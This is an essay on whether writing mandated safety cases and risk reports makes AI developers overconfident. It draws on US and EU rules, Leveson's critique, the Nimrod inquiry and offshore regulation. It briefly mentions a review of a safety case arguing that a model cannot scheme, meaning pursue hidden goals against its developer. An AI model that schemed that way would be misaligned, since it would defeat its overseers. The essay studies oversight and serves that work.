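# Do mandated safety cases and risk reports make AI developers overconfident?

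## What developers must write, and what overconfidence means here

Companies that build the most capable AI models increasingly have to explain in writing why they consider a model safe enough to use, or how dangerous they think it might be. Some do so because a law requires it, others because they signed a code of practice or adopted their own policy. The general term for these documents is *risk documentation*. One worry is that an engineer who spends two months building the argument that a model is safe may end up more confident of its safety than the evidence warrants, and so may her company.

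There are roughly three views on this question. The first is that arguing for a conclusion makes people believe it more. The second is that writing out an argument in full shows people where it is weak, so it should make them less confident, or at least confident about the right things. The third is that people bias their judgement because a launch or a fine depends on the conclusion, and would do so even without a document to write. No published study appears to have measured any of this directly in AI developers. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on other people and from older kinds of corporate disclosure, so applying it to a safety team at an AI company takes some care.

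### Safety cases and risk reports

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The system counts as unsafe until the argument persuades a reader otherwise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

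Suppose a developer wants to release a chatbot to the public and worries that someone might use it to make a biological weapon. A miniature safety case, loosely following a sketch by Buhl and colleagues but with invented details, could run like this:

- **Top claim:** releasing the model to the public for the next year does not create an unacceptable risk of a biological attack.
- **Sub-claim A:** a model that cannot guide a novice through the hard laboratory steps adds little to that risk.
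- **Sub-claim B:** this model cannot do so.
- **Sub-claim C:** better prompting and add-on tools will not make it able to within the year.
- **Evidence:** for A, consultation with biologists; for B, a test on which the model scored 31%, where the developer had drawn the danger line at 60%; for C, a forecast of how much such improvements usually add.

A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a step in the argument. Here a reviewer might notice that the testers ran the model without web search, which any customer can switch on. The 31% result may therefore understate what the model can do for a customer, though this doesn't show that the model is dangerous. The evidence no longer supports sub-claim B, so the top claim is unsupported until the testers repeat the test with web search or the developer narrows the release. A reviewer who found enough defeaters could write a *counter-case*, a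 structured argument that the developer has not shown the system to be safe.

Small doubts also add up. If the developer is 95% sure of each of the three sub-claims, and the doubts are independent, it should be only about 86% sure of the whole argument (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Buhl and colleagues want developers to explain how confident they are in each claim as well as in the conclusion, which would at least make this effect visible.

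A *risk report* covers much of the same ground, but its writers state how large the risks are and why, without presupposing that the model has met a safety standard. Given the same chatbot and the same tests, they might conclude that the risk is low but that the missing web-search test leaves it uncertain. The difference matters in practice because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved from safety cases to risk reports. Unlike a safety case, a risk report in principle doesn't give its writers a conclusion to defend from the start. In practice the difference may be smaller, because if the company can launch only with a finding of "low", the people writing the report know that too.

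Timing may matter as much as format. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when design starts and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have mostly treated it as a justification that developers write once the model exists and release is near. Developers who start that late have few ways left to make the model safer, so they mainly work on the argument. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge the criticism that safety cases give false assurance. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

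### What the law requires as of December 2026

Two American state laws and one European code set most of the formal requirements. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) archives its text. New York's counterpart is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate). In Europe, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

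| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, as a way to comply with the binding AI Act |
| Must the developer argue that risk is acceptable? | No: it discloses methods and summarises results | No: the same, with methods "in detail" | Yes, and it also reports methods and results |
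| Who reads the document? | The public; for internal use of models, the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public; for internal use of models, an office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office in full; the public at most in summary |
| What follows from a bad verdict? | Nothing directly; a fine of up to $1 million if the developer breaks its own framework | The same, with up to $3 million for repeat violations | The developer may not proceed until it has made the risk acceptable |

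The state laws place their main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Neither law makes release conditional on a favourable finding, so under them a developer could report a considerable catastrophic risk and still release the model.

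Both laws, however, let the state's attorney general seek a fine when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework. Because developers write these frameworks themselves, they decide how much legal weight a finding that a model is dangerous will carry. A company that has promised never to release a model above some danger threshold is in breach if it finds a model above the threshold and releases it. The same finding carries much less legal risk for a company that has promised only to "consider" the matter.

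New York may later require more. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how the March 2026 amendments brought the act into line with California's while giving the Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. The act also bars large developers from operating frontier models in the state without a current disclosure statement, but that statement covers things like ownership and contact details and requires no judgement about risk.

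The European system comes closer to requiring a safety case. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, broadly those that could affect a whole society. Companies can choose to show compliance by signing the Code of Practice, and those that don't sign must show it by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed.

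A signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, applies them with a safety margin, and proceeds only if the model passes. It then gives the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, a report with a "detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The justification corresponds to the argument of a safety case, and the conditions correspond to its scope. If the model does not pass, the signatory has to restrict or withhold it, add safeguards and assess it again.

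The chapter's drafters clearly had biased assessment in mind. Samwald and colleagues want the safety margin to reflect, among other things, the historical accuracy of similar assessments, so a company whose earlier judgements were too optimistic should leave a wider margin. Signatories also have to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which lets the AI Office form its own view of the results. The drafters list incentives and independence that encourage staff to assess risks without bias among the signs of a healthy risk culture. However, a company may express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", and it judges itself against criteria it wrote.

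European officials only recently gained the power to challenge such a judgement. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It is too early to tell how hard the office's staff will press companies on their reasoning.

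Companies also publish their own safety policies, which readers often confuse with the law. The safety frameworks that both states now require began as voluntary documents. A framework covers every frontier model a company makes, whereas a safety case covers one system. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the Code's rule on go/no-go decisions with published policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose to include safety cases in their policies, and neither state law requires one.

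### Published, private and warranted confidence

People who call a developer overconfident do not always make clear which levels of confidence they are comparing. *Published confidence* is how sure of safety the authors say they are in the document. *Private confidence* is how sure they, or the executives who make the decision, would say they were if asked in confidence. *Warranted confidence* is how sure a careful, disinterested reader of the same evidence would be. A developer is overconfident if its published confidence, its private confidence or both exceed the warranted level. If the authors declare more confidence than they feel, the problem is one of candour, which can exist without self-deception.

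An invented example shows why this matters for measuring the effect of writing. A safety engineer privately puts the chance of a serious incident in the first year after release at 8% before she starts drafting and at 3% when she has finished. The evidence supports 6%, and the published document gives 2%.

She began two percentage points too worried and ended three points too sure. That final error doesn't measure the effect of writing on her estimate, because a colleague who wrote nothing might also have estimated 3%. The one-point difference between her private figure and the printed one doesn't measure it either, since it reflects what she was willing to publish. Her fall from 8% to 3% is a closer measure, but in those two months she also saw new test results, talked to colleagues and watched the launch date approach, and any of these could have changed her estimate.

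What is missing is a comparison group: similar engineers who saw the same evidence over the same weeks, with the same stake in the launch, and did not draft. Say their estimates went from 8% to 5%. Then:

effect of writing = (3 − 8) − (5 − 8) = −2 percentage points

Writing lowered her estimate by two points, and it would have fallen the other three anyway. If the comparison group had also finished at 3%, writing would have had no effect, but she would be just as overconfident. If the group had stayed at 8%, writing would have caused the whole five-point fall.

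The figures should be averages over many people, because one engineer's result proves nothing. An experimenter should also choose the drafters at random, since people who volunteer to write safety cases may already trust the model more. Drafting can turn up evidence that nobody would otherwise have looked for, which changes how much confidence is warranted, so the experimenter would have to work out a new warranted figure for the drafters.

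Psychologists have names for several ways the two-point shift could come about. *Self-persuasion* is coming to believe a position because one has to argue for it. *Confirmation bias* is seeking and weighing evidence in ways that favour what one already believes or has to show; the engineer might look hard for flaws in a worrying test and accept a reassuring one with little checking. A *commitment effect* would later make her more reluctant to revise the 3% once she has stated it or acted on it. *Overprecision* means giving ranges that are too narrow, which is different from all three. Someone who insists that the risk lies between 5.9% and 6.1% is overprecise even if their best guess is exactly right.

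The state laws deal with some of these failings better than others. Both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. An engineer who believes the risk is 8% and knowingly has the company publish 2% is not acting in good faith. If she has persuaded herself that the risk is 3% and the company publishes 3%, she is sincere, so the statement would break the law only if it were unreasonable. If the evidence supports 6%, the 3% estimate would probably still pass as reasonable.

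### Why the warranted figure is hard to pin down

The example gave us the 6%, but nobody has that figure for a real model. The usual check on a forecaster is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on about one in ten of the days a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain. This check works for rain because there are many days on which to compare forecasts with the weather.

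Catastrophes from AI would have to be very rare for anyone to call the risk acceptable, which makes it hard to check a risk estimate against experience. In their illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a probability of one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. If ten models are each exactly at that limit, the chance that they run for a year without such an event is 99.9999%. If each is a thousand times more dangerous, the chance is still 99.9%, so a year without a catastrophe hardly distinguishes the two cases. Ruling out the higher risk with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe, and the models would be out of use long before then.

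Researchers can fall back on smaller predictions that resolve sooner, such as whether outside testers will break a safeguard within a month. They can also ask a panel of disinterested experts to read the evidence. Both methods are useful but limited, because good calibration on safeguards does not guarantee good calibration on catastrophes, and experts' estimates from the same evidence may differ by a factor of ten or more.

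Vague thresholds are another difficulty. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which is the maximum risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

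These scores should be treated with some caution because the assessors used judgement and graded what companies had written down in 2025, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so immature science does not explain the whole shortfall.

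The missing tolerance matters because the consequences of an error depend on it. The engineer in the earlier example estimated 3% when 6% was warranted. If her company's limit is 5%, her error lets a model pass that should fail. If the limit is 10%, the model passes either way, so her overconfidence doesn't affect the release. If the limit is just "acceptable", nobody outside the company can tell whether her error changed the outcome, and she may not know herself.

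A study could still establish that drafting lowers people's estimates of risk without anyone settling the true risk, because the two-percentage-point difference was calculated without the 6%. Judging whether the lower estimates are worse does require a warranted figure, or at least a decent stand-in for it.

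## The case that arguing for safety breeds overconfidence

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on system safety for over thirty years and helped investigate several major accidents. She took up the subject after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, when many people wanted American regulators to adopt safety cases for offshore drilling. Leveson advised the presidential commission on the spill and helped write its report, but had reservations about its support for safety cases.

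In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) objects to safety cases, a term she reserves for arguments for why a system is safe. She calls the wider family "assurance cases". Much of her criticism would not apply to a risk report that really left open whether the system was safe.

### How a one-sided search goes wrong

An engineer who has to write a safety case knows the conclusion before she collects any evidence. Leveson said in testimony on offshore drilling that "people look for evidence that supports the goal they are trying to achieve". They don't usually look for evidence against it, and they often ignore such evidence when they find it. This confirmation bias doesn't require dishonesty. The engineer may check every item carefully and still end up with a misleading collection because she looked mainly for evidence that supported her conclusion.

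A hypothetical example shows how much dismissing failed tests can raise a developer's confidence. Suppose she starts out 50% sure that a model is safe and runs six independent tests, of which it passes four and fails two. A safe model would pass each test 90% of the time, and an unsafe one 60% of the time. Each pass therefore multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), and each failure divides them by four (0.4 ÷ 0.1). The six results should lower her confidence overall, to about 24%. If she decides that the two failed tests were badly designed and counts only the passes, her confidence rises to about 84%.

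She may be right that the two tests were bad, but she would never have examined the design of a test the model had passed. She now privately holds the 84% confidence she published, so she hasn't misled anyone on purpose. If a colleague had taken the failures seriously, been 24% confident in private and published only the four passes, the document would have been the same.

One can add that an engineer filling in an argument is more or less finished once every claim has some evidence under it. In the chatbot example from the previous section, she reaches that point as soon as she has a reassuring test score for the claim that the model cannot guide a novice. The task itself gives her no reason to ask whether the testers should have switched on web search.

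Leveson (2014) doubts that a reviewer would ask, and argues in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a mailing-list thread for safety engineers, that reviewers suffer from the same bias as authors. A reviewer who receives a finished argument tends to check the steps that are there, and in the calculation above would see four passes and arrive at 84% too. In his *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, a former British offshore regulator, disputes much of what Leveson says but takes the point about bias seriously. He relies on rigorous challenge by the regulator to deal with it.

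Leveson also thinks few regulators have the expertise to mount such a challenge. She describes meeting a European regulator who accepted companies' probability calculations because the systems had become too complex for his staff to understand in detail. She asked how they could tell whether the calculations were reasonable, and he had no answer. She also reports that Norway had about 100 highly trained specialists overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had roughly 60 inspectors for 3,500. An American inspector covering nearly 60 installations would probably have to take most of each argument on trust.

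### Trying to show that the system is unsafe

Leveson proposes instead that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. Outsiders may find that easier than the developer's own staff. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports important gaps in Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to pursue hidden goals against its developer's wishes. The reviewers expect independent review to counter developers' confirmation bias.

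For the chatbot, an analyst would start from the attack and work backwards, asking how a customer could get usable laboratory guidance out of the model. The customer might switch on web search, attach other software, or spread questions over several accounts. The developer can then test or block each route, and the analyst would notice early on that the web-search test is missing. Finding no route is some evidence of safety if the analyst tried hard, but very little if she gave up after an afternoon.

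Leveson has turned this way of thinking into a formal method called Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, which engineers use to look for technical, human and organisational causes that could combine to produce an unacceptable outcome. She told her audience that safety "cannot be argued in after the fact", so she wants engineers to use the method from the beginning of a design, while they can still change it.

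Leveson also prefers that regulators prescribe procedures. In a later message in the same thread, she maintains that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, since the company doesn't select what to tell the regulator. The European code applies this principle by requiring random samples of test results. Prescription does remove one opportunity for bias, but her claim seems too strong as a general rule, because engineers still interpret the results of a prescribed test, and those who expect good news can misread them.

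As evidence, Leveson says that most of the published safety cases she has seen were incorrect, which is an expert's impression and not a count. She also points out that civil aviation, which relies on prescriptive rules, has one of the best accident records. But aviation differs from oil drilling in many other ways, and in the same discussion she warns that tying countries' accident rates to their styles of regulation is "dicey at best". She asks for a proper scientific comparison and says that supporters of safety cases haven't provided one.

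Her argument also gives better reason to expect a one-sided safety case than an overconfident author. A one-sided search will produce a one-sided safety case almost by definition, but it makes the author overconfident only if they forget, or fail to allow for, how they searched. A defence barrister can build an excellent case without believing that the client is innocent. It is an empirical question whether engineers likewise keep their beliefs separate from the case they argue, and experiments on advocacy have some bearing on it.

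### The Nimrod safety case

Leveson's main example is the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The fire probably began when fuel overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a very hot air duct in a bay low in the fuselage. The danger had built up over decades. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected more hot-air equipment in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

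The hazard was therefore well established when work on a safety case for the Nimrod began in 2001. The manufacturer, by then called BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The whole exercise took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review's figures, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

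Those involved had largely decided that the Nimrod was safe before they started its safety case. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years, and he thought this had turned the safety case into a box-ticking exercise. The people at the Nimrods' home base were best placed to disagree, but in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that none of them had helped to draw up the safety case and very few knew it existed.

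BAE Systems' engineers listed the fire hazard as number H73, but they failed to assess it properly and left it marked "Open" and "Unclassified". They left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified, many with only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave its customer the impression that it had finished. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company had deliberately kept quiet about how many hazards remained.

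The customer didn't find out, because hardly anyone checked. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the company's reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. In his speech, Haddon-Cave says the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

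The project team then had to judge the hazards that BAE Systems had left open. It classed H73 as "Tolerable", a rating Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong. In November 2004, about four months before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". He concluded that a competent safety case would have caught the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230.

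### What the people involved believed

The engineers already believed the aircraft was safe when they began the safety case, because it had been flying for thirty years, so they don't seem to have argued themselves into that belief. The belief seems to have made their work careless, but nothing in Haddon-Cave's account shows that writing the safety case made them any surer.

If BAE Systems' managers deliberately hid the number of open hazards, their problem was a lack of candour about the state of the safety case rather than overconfidence in it. They would have known that the work was less complete than they made it look, though they may still have thought that the aircraft was safe.

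The customer and the adviser come closer to what Leveson fears. Haddon-Cave says their representatives "were lulled into a false sense of security". But the adviser had not read the reports and the customer had not read them properly, so the quality of the argument can't have reassured them. More likely, they were reassured simply because there was a large report, which BAE Systems' staff presented as finished. A box-ticking document can mislead in this way without convincing anyone who studies it, including the people who wrote it.

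The decision to class H73 as tolerable is the best candidate for confirmation bias. People who took the aircraft's safety for granted judged an awkward remaining hazard acceptable on what Haddon-Cave calls an unrealistic basis. But carelessness explains the decision about as well. He also describes the team as "sloppy and complacent", and the organisation that supported the fleet was under heavy pressure to cut its costs by 20% in five years. No inquiry can establish what the same people would have concluded about the Nimrod if nobody had asked them for a safety case. Haddon-Cave was also investigating a disaster, which tells us little about how often safety cases mislead people.

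His wider criticisms fit Leveson's account better than the accident itself does. He complained that military safety cases tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies" that argued equipment was safe without examining why it might not be. He recommended that the ministry rename them "Risk Cases" and write them in-house, but he still called them invaluable and wanted to keep them. In the speech he also passed on a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, that elaborate argument diagrams give "both the makers and viewers a warm sense of over-confidence". Kelly's warning at least concerns authors' confidence, though he was speaking from experience and had not measured it.

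Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown it to be "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. His abstract doesn't name those researchers or mention any measurement of authors' beliefs. Hobbs himself tested whether the notation used to set out a safety argument influences its structure. Some notations may leave more room for doubts than others, but two people can structure an argument differently and be equally confident in it. Even a large effect of notation would therefore not show that writing the argument had made anyone more confident.

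### Why AI developers might be more exposed

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, apply the worry to AI companies. They distinguish reasoning toward an accurate answer from reasoning toward a particular one, and suspect that developers who write safety cases for their own models will do the latter. For example, a developer who wants to show that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks might test it on substitute tasks that are less likely to reveal that ability. The tests would be genuine and the scores accurate, but the developer would learn less about the model than it thought.

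Barrett and colleagues still support safety cases. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer, whose bias does little harm because a prosecutor argues the other side. This comparison supports much of Leveson's position, since it gives no reason to trust a developer's argument when nobody argues against it.

Safety cases for AI are also likely to be long, so small biases can add up. Barrett and colleagues worked through a fragment of a cyberattack argument with seven independent parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95% sure of the whole, a developer would need to be about 99.3% sure of each part. If the evidence warrants only 97% confidence in each part, the developer has overestimated each one by little more than two percentage points, but should be only 81% sure of the whole, not 95%.

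When hazards are new, it is harder to know which ones a safety case has missed. The Nimrod's engineers had H73 on their list, and anyone who read the list could see that the hazard was unresolved. AI developers have less experience to help them decide which hazards to list. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies Leveson's method to AI, developers who don't search for hazards systematically cannot be highly certain that they have found all the significant ones. This claim is about missed hazards rather than overconfidence, but a hazard that nobody has thought of leaves no visible gap in the safety case, so the author has little reason to doubt it.

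In the car and aircraft industries, as Barrett and colleagues point out, standards can define how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no such standard, so developers decide for themselves when they have done enough, often with a launch date approaching. Similarly, Leveson observed that some of the American companies that pressed for safety cases hoped to save time and money by escaping stricter procedures. This commercial pressure would bias a company's judgement even if it wrote no safety case or risk report, so it strengthens the case against writing them only if doing so makes the bias worse.

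The shortage of past accidents probably both weakens and strengthens the argument that safety cases breed overconfidence. The Nimrod's long record made people complacent, and no AI model has a thirty-year record. But Leveson's testimony describes how commonly people assume that risk is falling after a period in which nothing has gone wrong, and AI companies can build up such a period quickly, one release at a time. As calculated in the previous section, a few years without a catastrophe are almost no evidence that the risk is as low as a safety case might claim. The shortage also weakens Leveson's remedy, which is prescriptive rules based on historical precedent, because there is very little precedent for catastrophes caused by AI.

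## The case that writing the argument exposes its weak points

Most defenders of safety cases accept that developers tend to favour good news about their own systems. They argue that a company must decide whether to release a model even if it writes no safety case, and that whoever decides will have some argument in mind, even if it is only that the tests looked fine. If nobody writes that argument down, it is still optimistic, but nobody can check it.

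### What a written argument makes visible

The chatbot safety case from earlier depended on three sub-claims, the second about what the model can do now and the third about what better prompting and tools might add within a year. Suppose the engineer was 90% sure of this argument before writing it out. When she writes it out, she gives the first two sub-claims 95% each but the third only 80%, because it is a forecast. If the doubts are independent, she should be about 72% sure that the whole argument holds (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80). Even if they aren't, she can't consistently be more than 80% sure of it, because it depends on the third sub-claim.

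She might still be 90% sure that the release is safe, since a model can be safe even if this argument for its safety fails. But then she has some further reason that she hasn't written down, and her colleague can ask what it is.

She can also see from the written version where more work would help. Extra testing that raised the second sub-claim from 95% to 99% would raise the whole argument only from 72% to 75%. A shorter release period that raised the third sub-claim to 95% would raise the whole argument to 86%. Without the breakdown, she might well have run more tests, because that is what she knows how to do.

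Buhl and colleagues, who made an early proposal for safety cases in AI, expect a safety case to combine different sorts of evidence in one assessment and to make it easier to see what follows when a piece of evidence changes, for instance because a safeguard has stopped working. They also expect it to let people who disagree about a model find the step they disagree on.

They also want developers to keep checking the claims after release. If a safety case puts a safeguard's success rate at 99% and the developer then measures 95%, it has learned that it was overconfident about at least that step. The same measurement would not have shown that an engineer was overconfident if they had only called the safeguard "pretty good".

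Writing out a safety argument doesn't by itself make an author look for evidence against it. Hawkins (2025), a safety researcher at the University of York, accepts that confirmation bias is a weakness of current practice and tries to address this in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*. His method has authors stop after each level of the argument and list the significant reasons it might fail. They have to deal with each one before they go on, for example by rebutting it, changing the system or arranging to monitor the problem in use.

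Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the method with a simplified insulin pump, whose listed hazards are high blood sugar, low blood sugar and infection. When they ask whether the list is complete, experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients could be allergic to the materials, so they add that hazard and a new claim that the safety case must support. They also ask whether users might modify the pump, but dismiss this because their own tests show that it is tamper-proof.

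Authors who use this method choose the objections and decide whether they have answered them. Someone who already believes the pump is safe may list mainly the objections she knows how to meet. Hawkins therefore keeps independent review as a separate stage and wants authors to preserve old objections for reviewers to see. He has not yet validated the method on more complex systems.

### The replies to Leveson

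Wilkinson's main factual objection is to Leveson's claim that some industries that adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced "much higher accident rates". He says that she gives no source and that published figures for the North Sea don't support the claim. This removes a piece of evidence against safety cases, but the figures he cites begin only in the late 1990s, several years after Britain introduced offshore safety cases, so they can't show whether accidents fell when safety cases arrived. He also warns that ordinary injury statistics are a poor guide to the risk of a major disaster, and that disasters are too rare to provide much data.

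Wilkinson also thinks Leveson's preferred alternative has the same problem. A regulator who prescribes rules is in effect telling companies that they will be safe if they follow them, and that claim is just as hard to prove. Rules may work for American nuclear submarines, Leveson's comparison, because one organisation runs a fairly uniform fleet, but oil platforms come in many designs and belong to many companies. Buhl and colleagues reason similarly about AI, where systems change quickly and experts have little confidence about which precise measures reduce risk. This is a good reason not to depend on rules alone, but it doesn't make the person writing a safety case any less biased.

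Wilkinson helped to develop the British offshore system and was the principal architect of Australia's offshore regulator, so he is not neutral. He complains that Leveson relied too heavily on the Nimrod, which he considers a seriously flawed example of a safety case. He may be right, but if every bad safety case counts as a flawed example, no accident could be evidence against the method.

The British offshore industry offers some evidence on whether safety cases expose problems. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and Britain later required a safety case for every offshore installation. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, reviewed the early results in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). By the end of March 1995 its assessors had raised 588 issues that would or might stop it from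 accepting a safety case. One company replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform. The owner of a drilling rig failed to show that the risks to its crew were tolerable, then withdrew its safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain.

This is decent evidence that a written argument gives critics something to attack. It is weaker evidence that writing the argument helps its authors, who had submitted their safety cases with these problems unresolved. Some managers did say the risk calculations had revealed previously unknown risks, and one told researchers that the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles". HSE also suspects that companies did more thorough work because they knew a regulator would probe it.

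The evaluation's most impressive figure is a drop of about 70% in expected deaths at 13 installations, from about 4 a year to 1.19. The operators' own estimates for before and after their planned improvements implied this drop. HSE cautions that commercial changes and other regulations probably contributed, and three old platforms account for 82% of the fall. HSE also hopes that comparing the two sets of estimates will cancel out many errors, but an operator that was too optimistic about its own improvements would understate only the second figure.

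The evaluation also measured confidence, though mostly among people who had not written any part of a safety case. Of 1,102 offshore workers who returned a questionnaire, 72% said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks, and eight people said it made them less confident. HSE reports this as a good result, and it may be, but more than one in five thought that HSE itself was responsible for producing the safety cases, so some of their confidence may have rested on a misunderstanding. In a later review of the offshore rules, HSE found that the system was "still considered to be the most effective" approach. That review relied partly on HSE's own data, but also on surveys and workshops with companies, safety representatives and regulators, so much of its evidence is opinion too.

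Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, objects to Leveson's diagnosis. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Ladkin (2014) argues that "confirmation bias" originally meant something narrower than a one-sided search for evidence. Someone believes a thing, acts as if it were true, has experiences that seem to fit it, and believes it more just because of that. His example is a vicar who, late for the Sunday service, races a bicycle with poor brakes down to a main street where few drivers keep to the speed limit. No car has ever been there at the wrong moment, so the vicar carries on.

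Under this definition, a safety case can produce confirmation bias only once people have accepted it and begun to act on it. Ladkin recognises a different bias, that of believing a safety case because it is very long and because dedicated, honest people worked hard on it. He thinks this bias deserves its own name.

Much of this dispute is about terminology, and a one-sided search for evidence needs correcting whatever it is called. Still, Ladkin is right that these are separate problems. Making authors list counter-evidence may correct a one-sided search, but it also lengthens the document and may make it more impressive to a reader who can't follow it.

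He is less convincing when he says that it is hard to accuse people of bias if they reach the truth, unless they got there by luck. The engineer in the previous section dismissed two failed tests, and so ended up 84% sure that the model was safe when she should have been 24% sure. She reasoned badly even if the model is safe. With catastrophic risks from AI, we may never find out whether she was right.

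### Safety cases at AI companies

Safety engineers also answer the critics by saying that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. Feakins and colleagues compare AI models to aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not just because no aircraft crashed during tests. A developer that tests a finished model and reports no problems has only the testing part of that argument.

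Feakins and colleagues sketch how a developer might deal with the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. The model learns dangerous material from its training data, and the developer can't remove all of it. So the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, notes that this is imperfect, and adds another safeguard. Somebody then has to accept responsibility for the remaining risk. If the developer writes the argument during this process, each gap becomes the next thing to work on. Feakins and colleagues expect this to help builders notice gaps, but they illustrate it with published research and have not tried it at a company.

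They use the same point against Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, so his criticism applies to the version that AI researchers have adopted. That reply seems fair but incomplete. AI companies release models quickly and under commercial pressure, and the safety cases they are likely to write matter more than proper ones.

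Buhl and colleagues want developers to start writing safety cases now, because that is how the field will learn, but they don't want decision-makers to rely on them until the methods are more robust. A company that has spent months on a safety case may find it hard not to rely on it. Buhl and colleagues also want different people to write and review each safety case, and they warn that without capable reviewers, errors and confirmation bias may affect it significantly.

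Holden Karnofsky has described working on such a document at Anthropic. In May 2025 the company activated stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model posed little risk of helping novices produce chemical or biological weapons. The report was meant to explain to Anthropic's board and the public why the company believed the safeguards met its own standard.

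He found the exercise helpful. The authors had to gather information from many sources into one place, and he felt that this left the company much better able to see its biggest remaining weaknesses and the parts its case depended on most. Defenders of safety cases predict almost exactly this. It is also a fairly hard test of their theory, because the authors were explaining why Anthropic had met a standard, and Leveson expects that kind of task to hide weaknesses.

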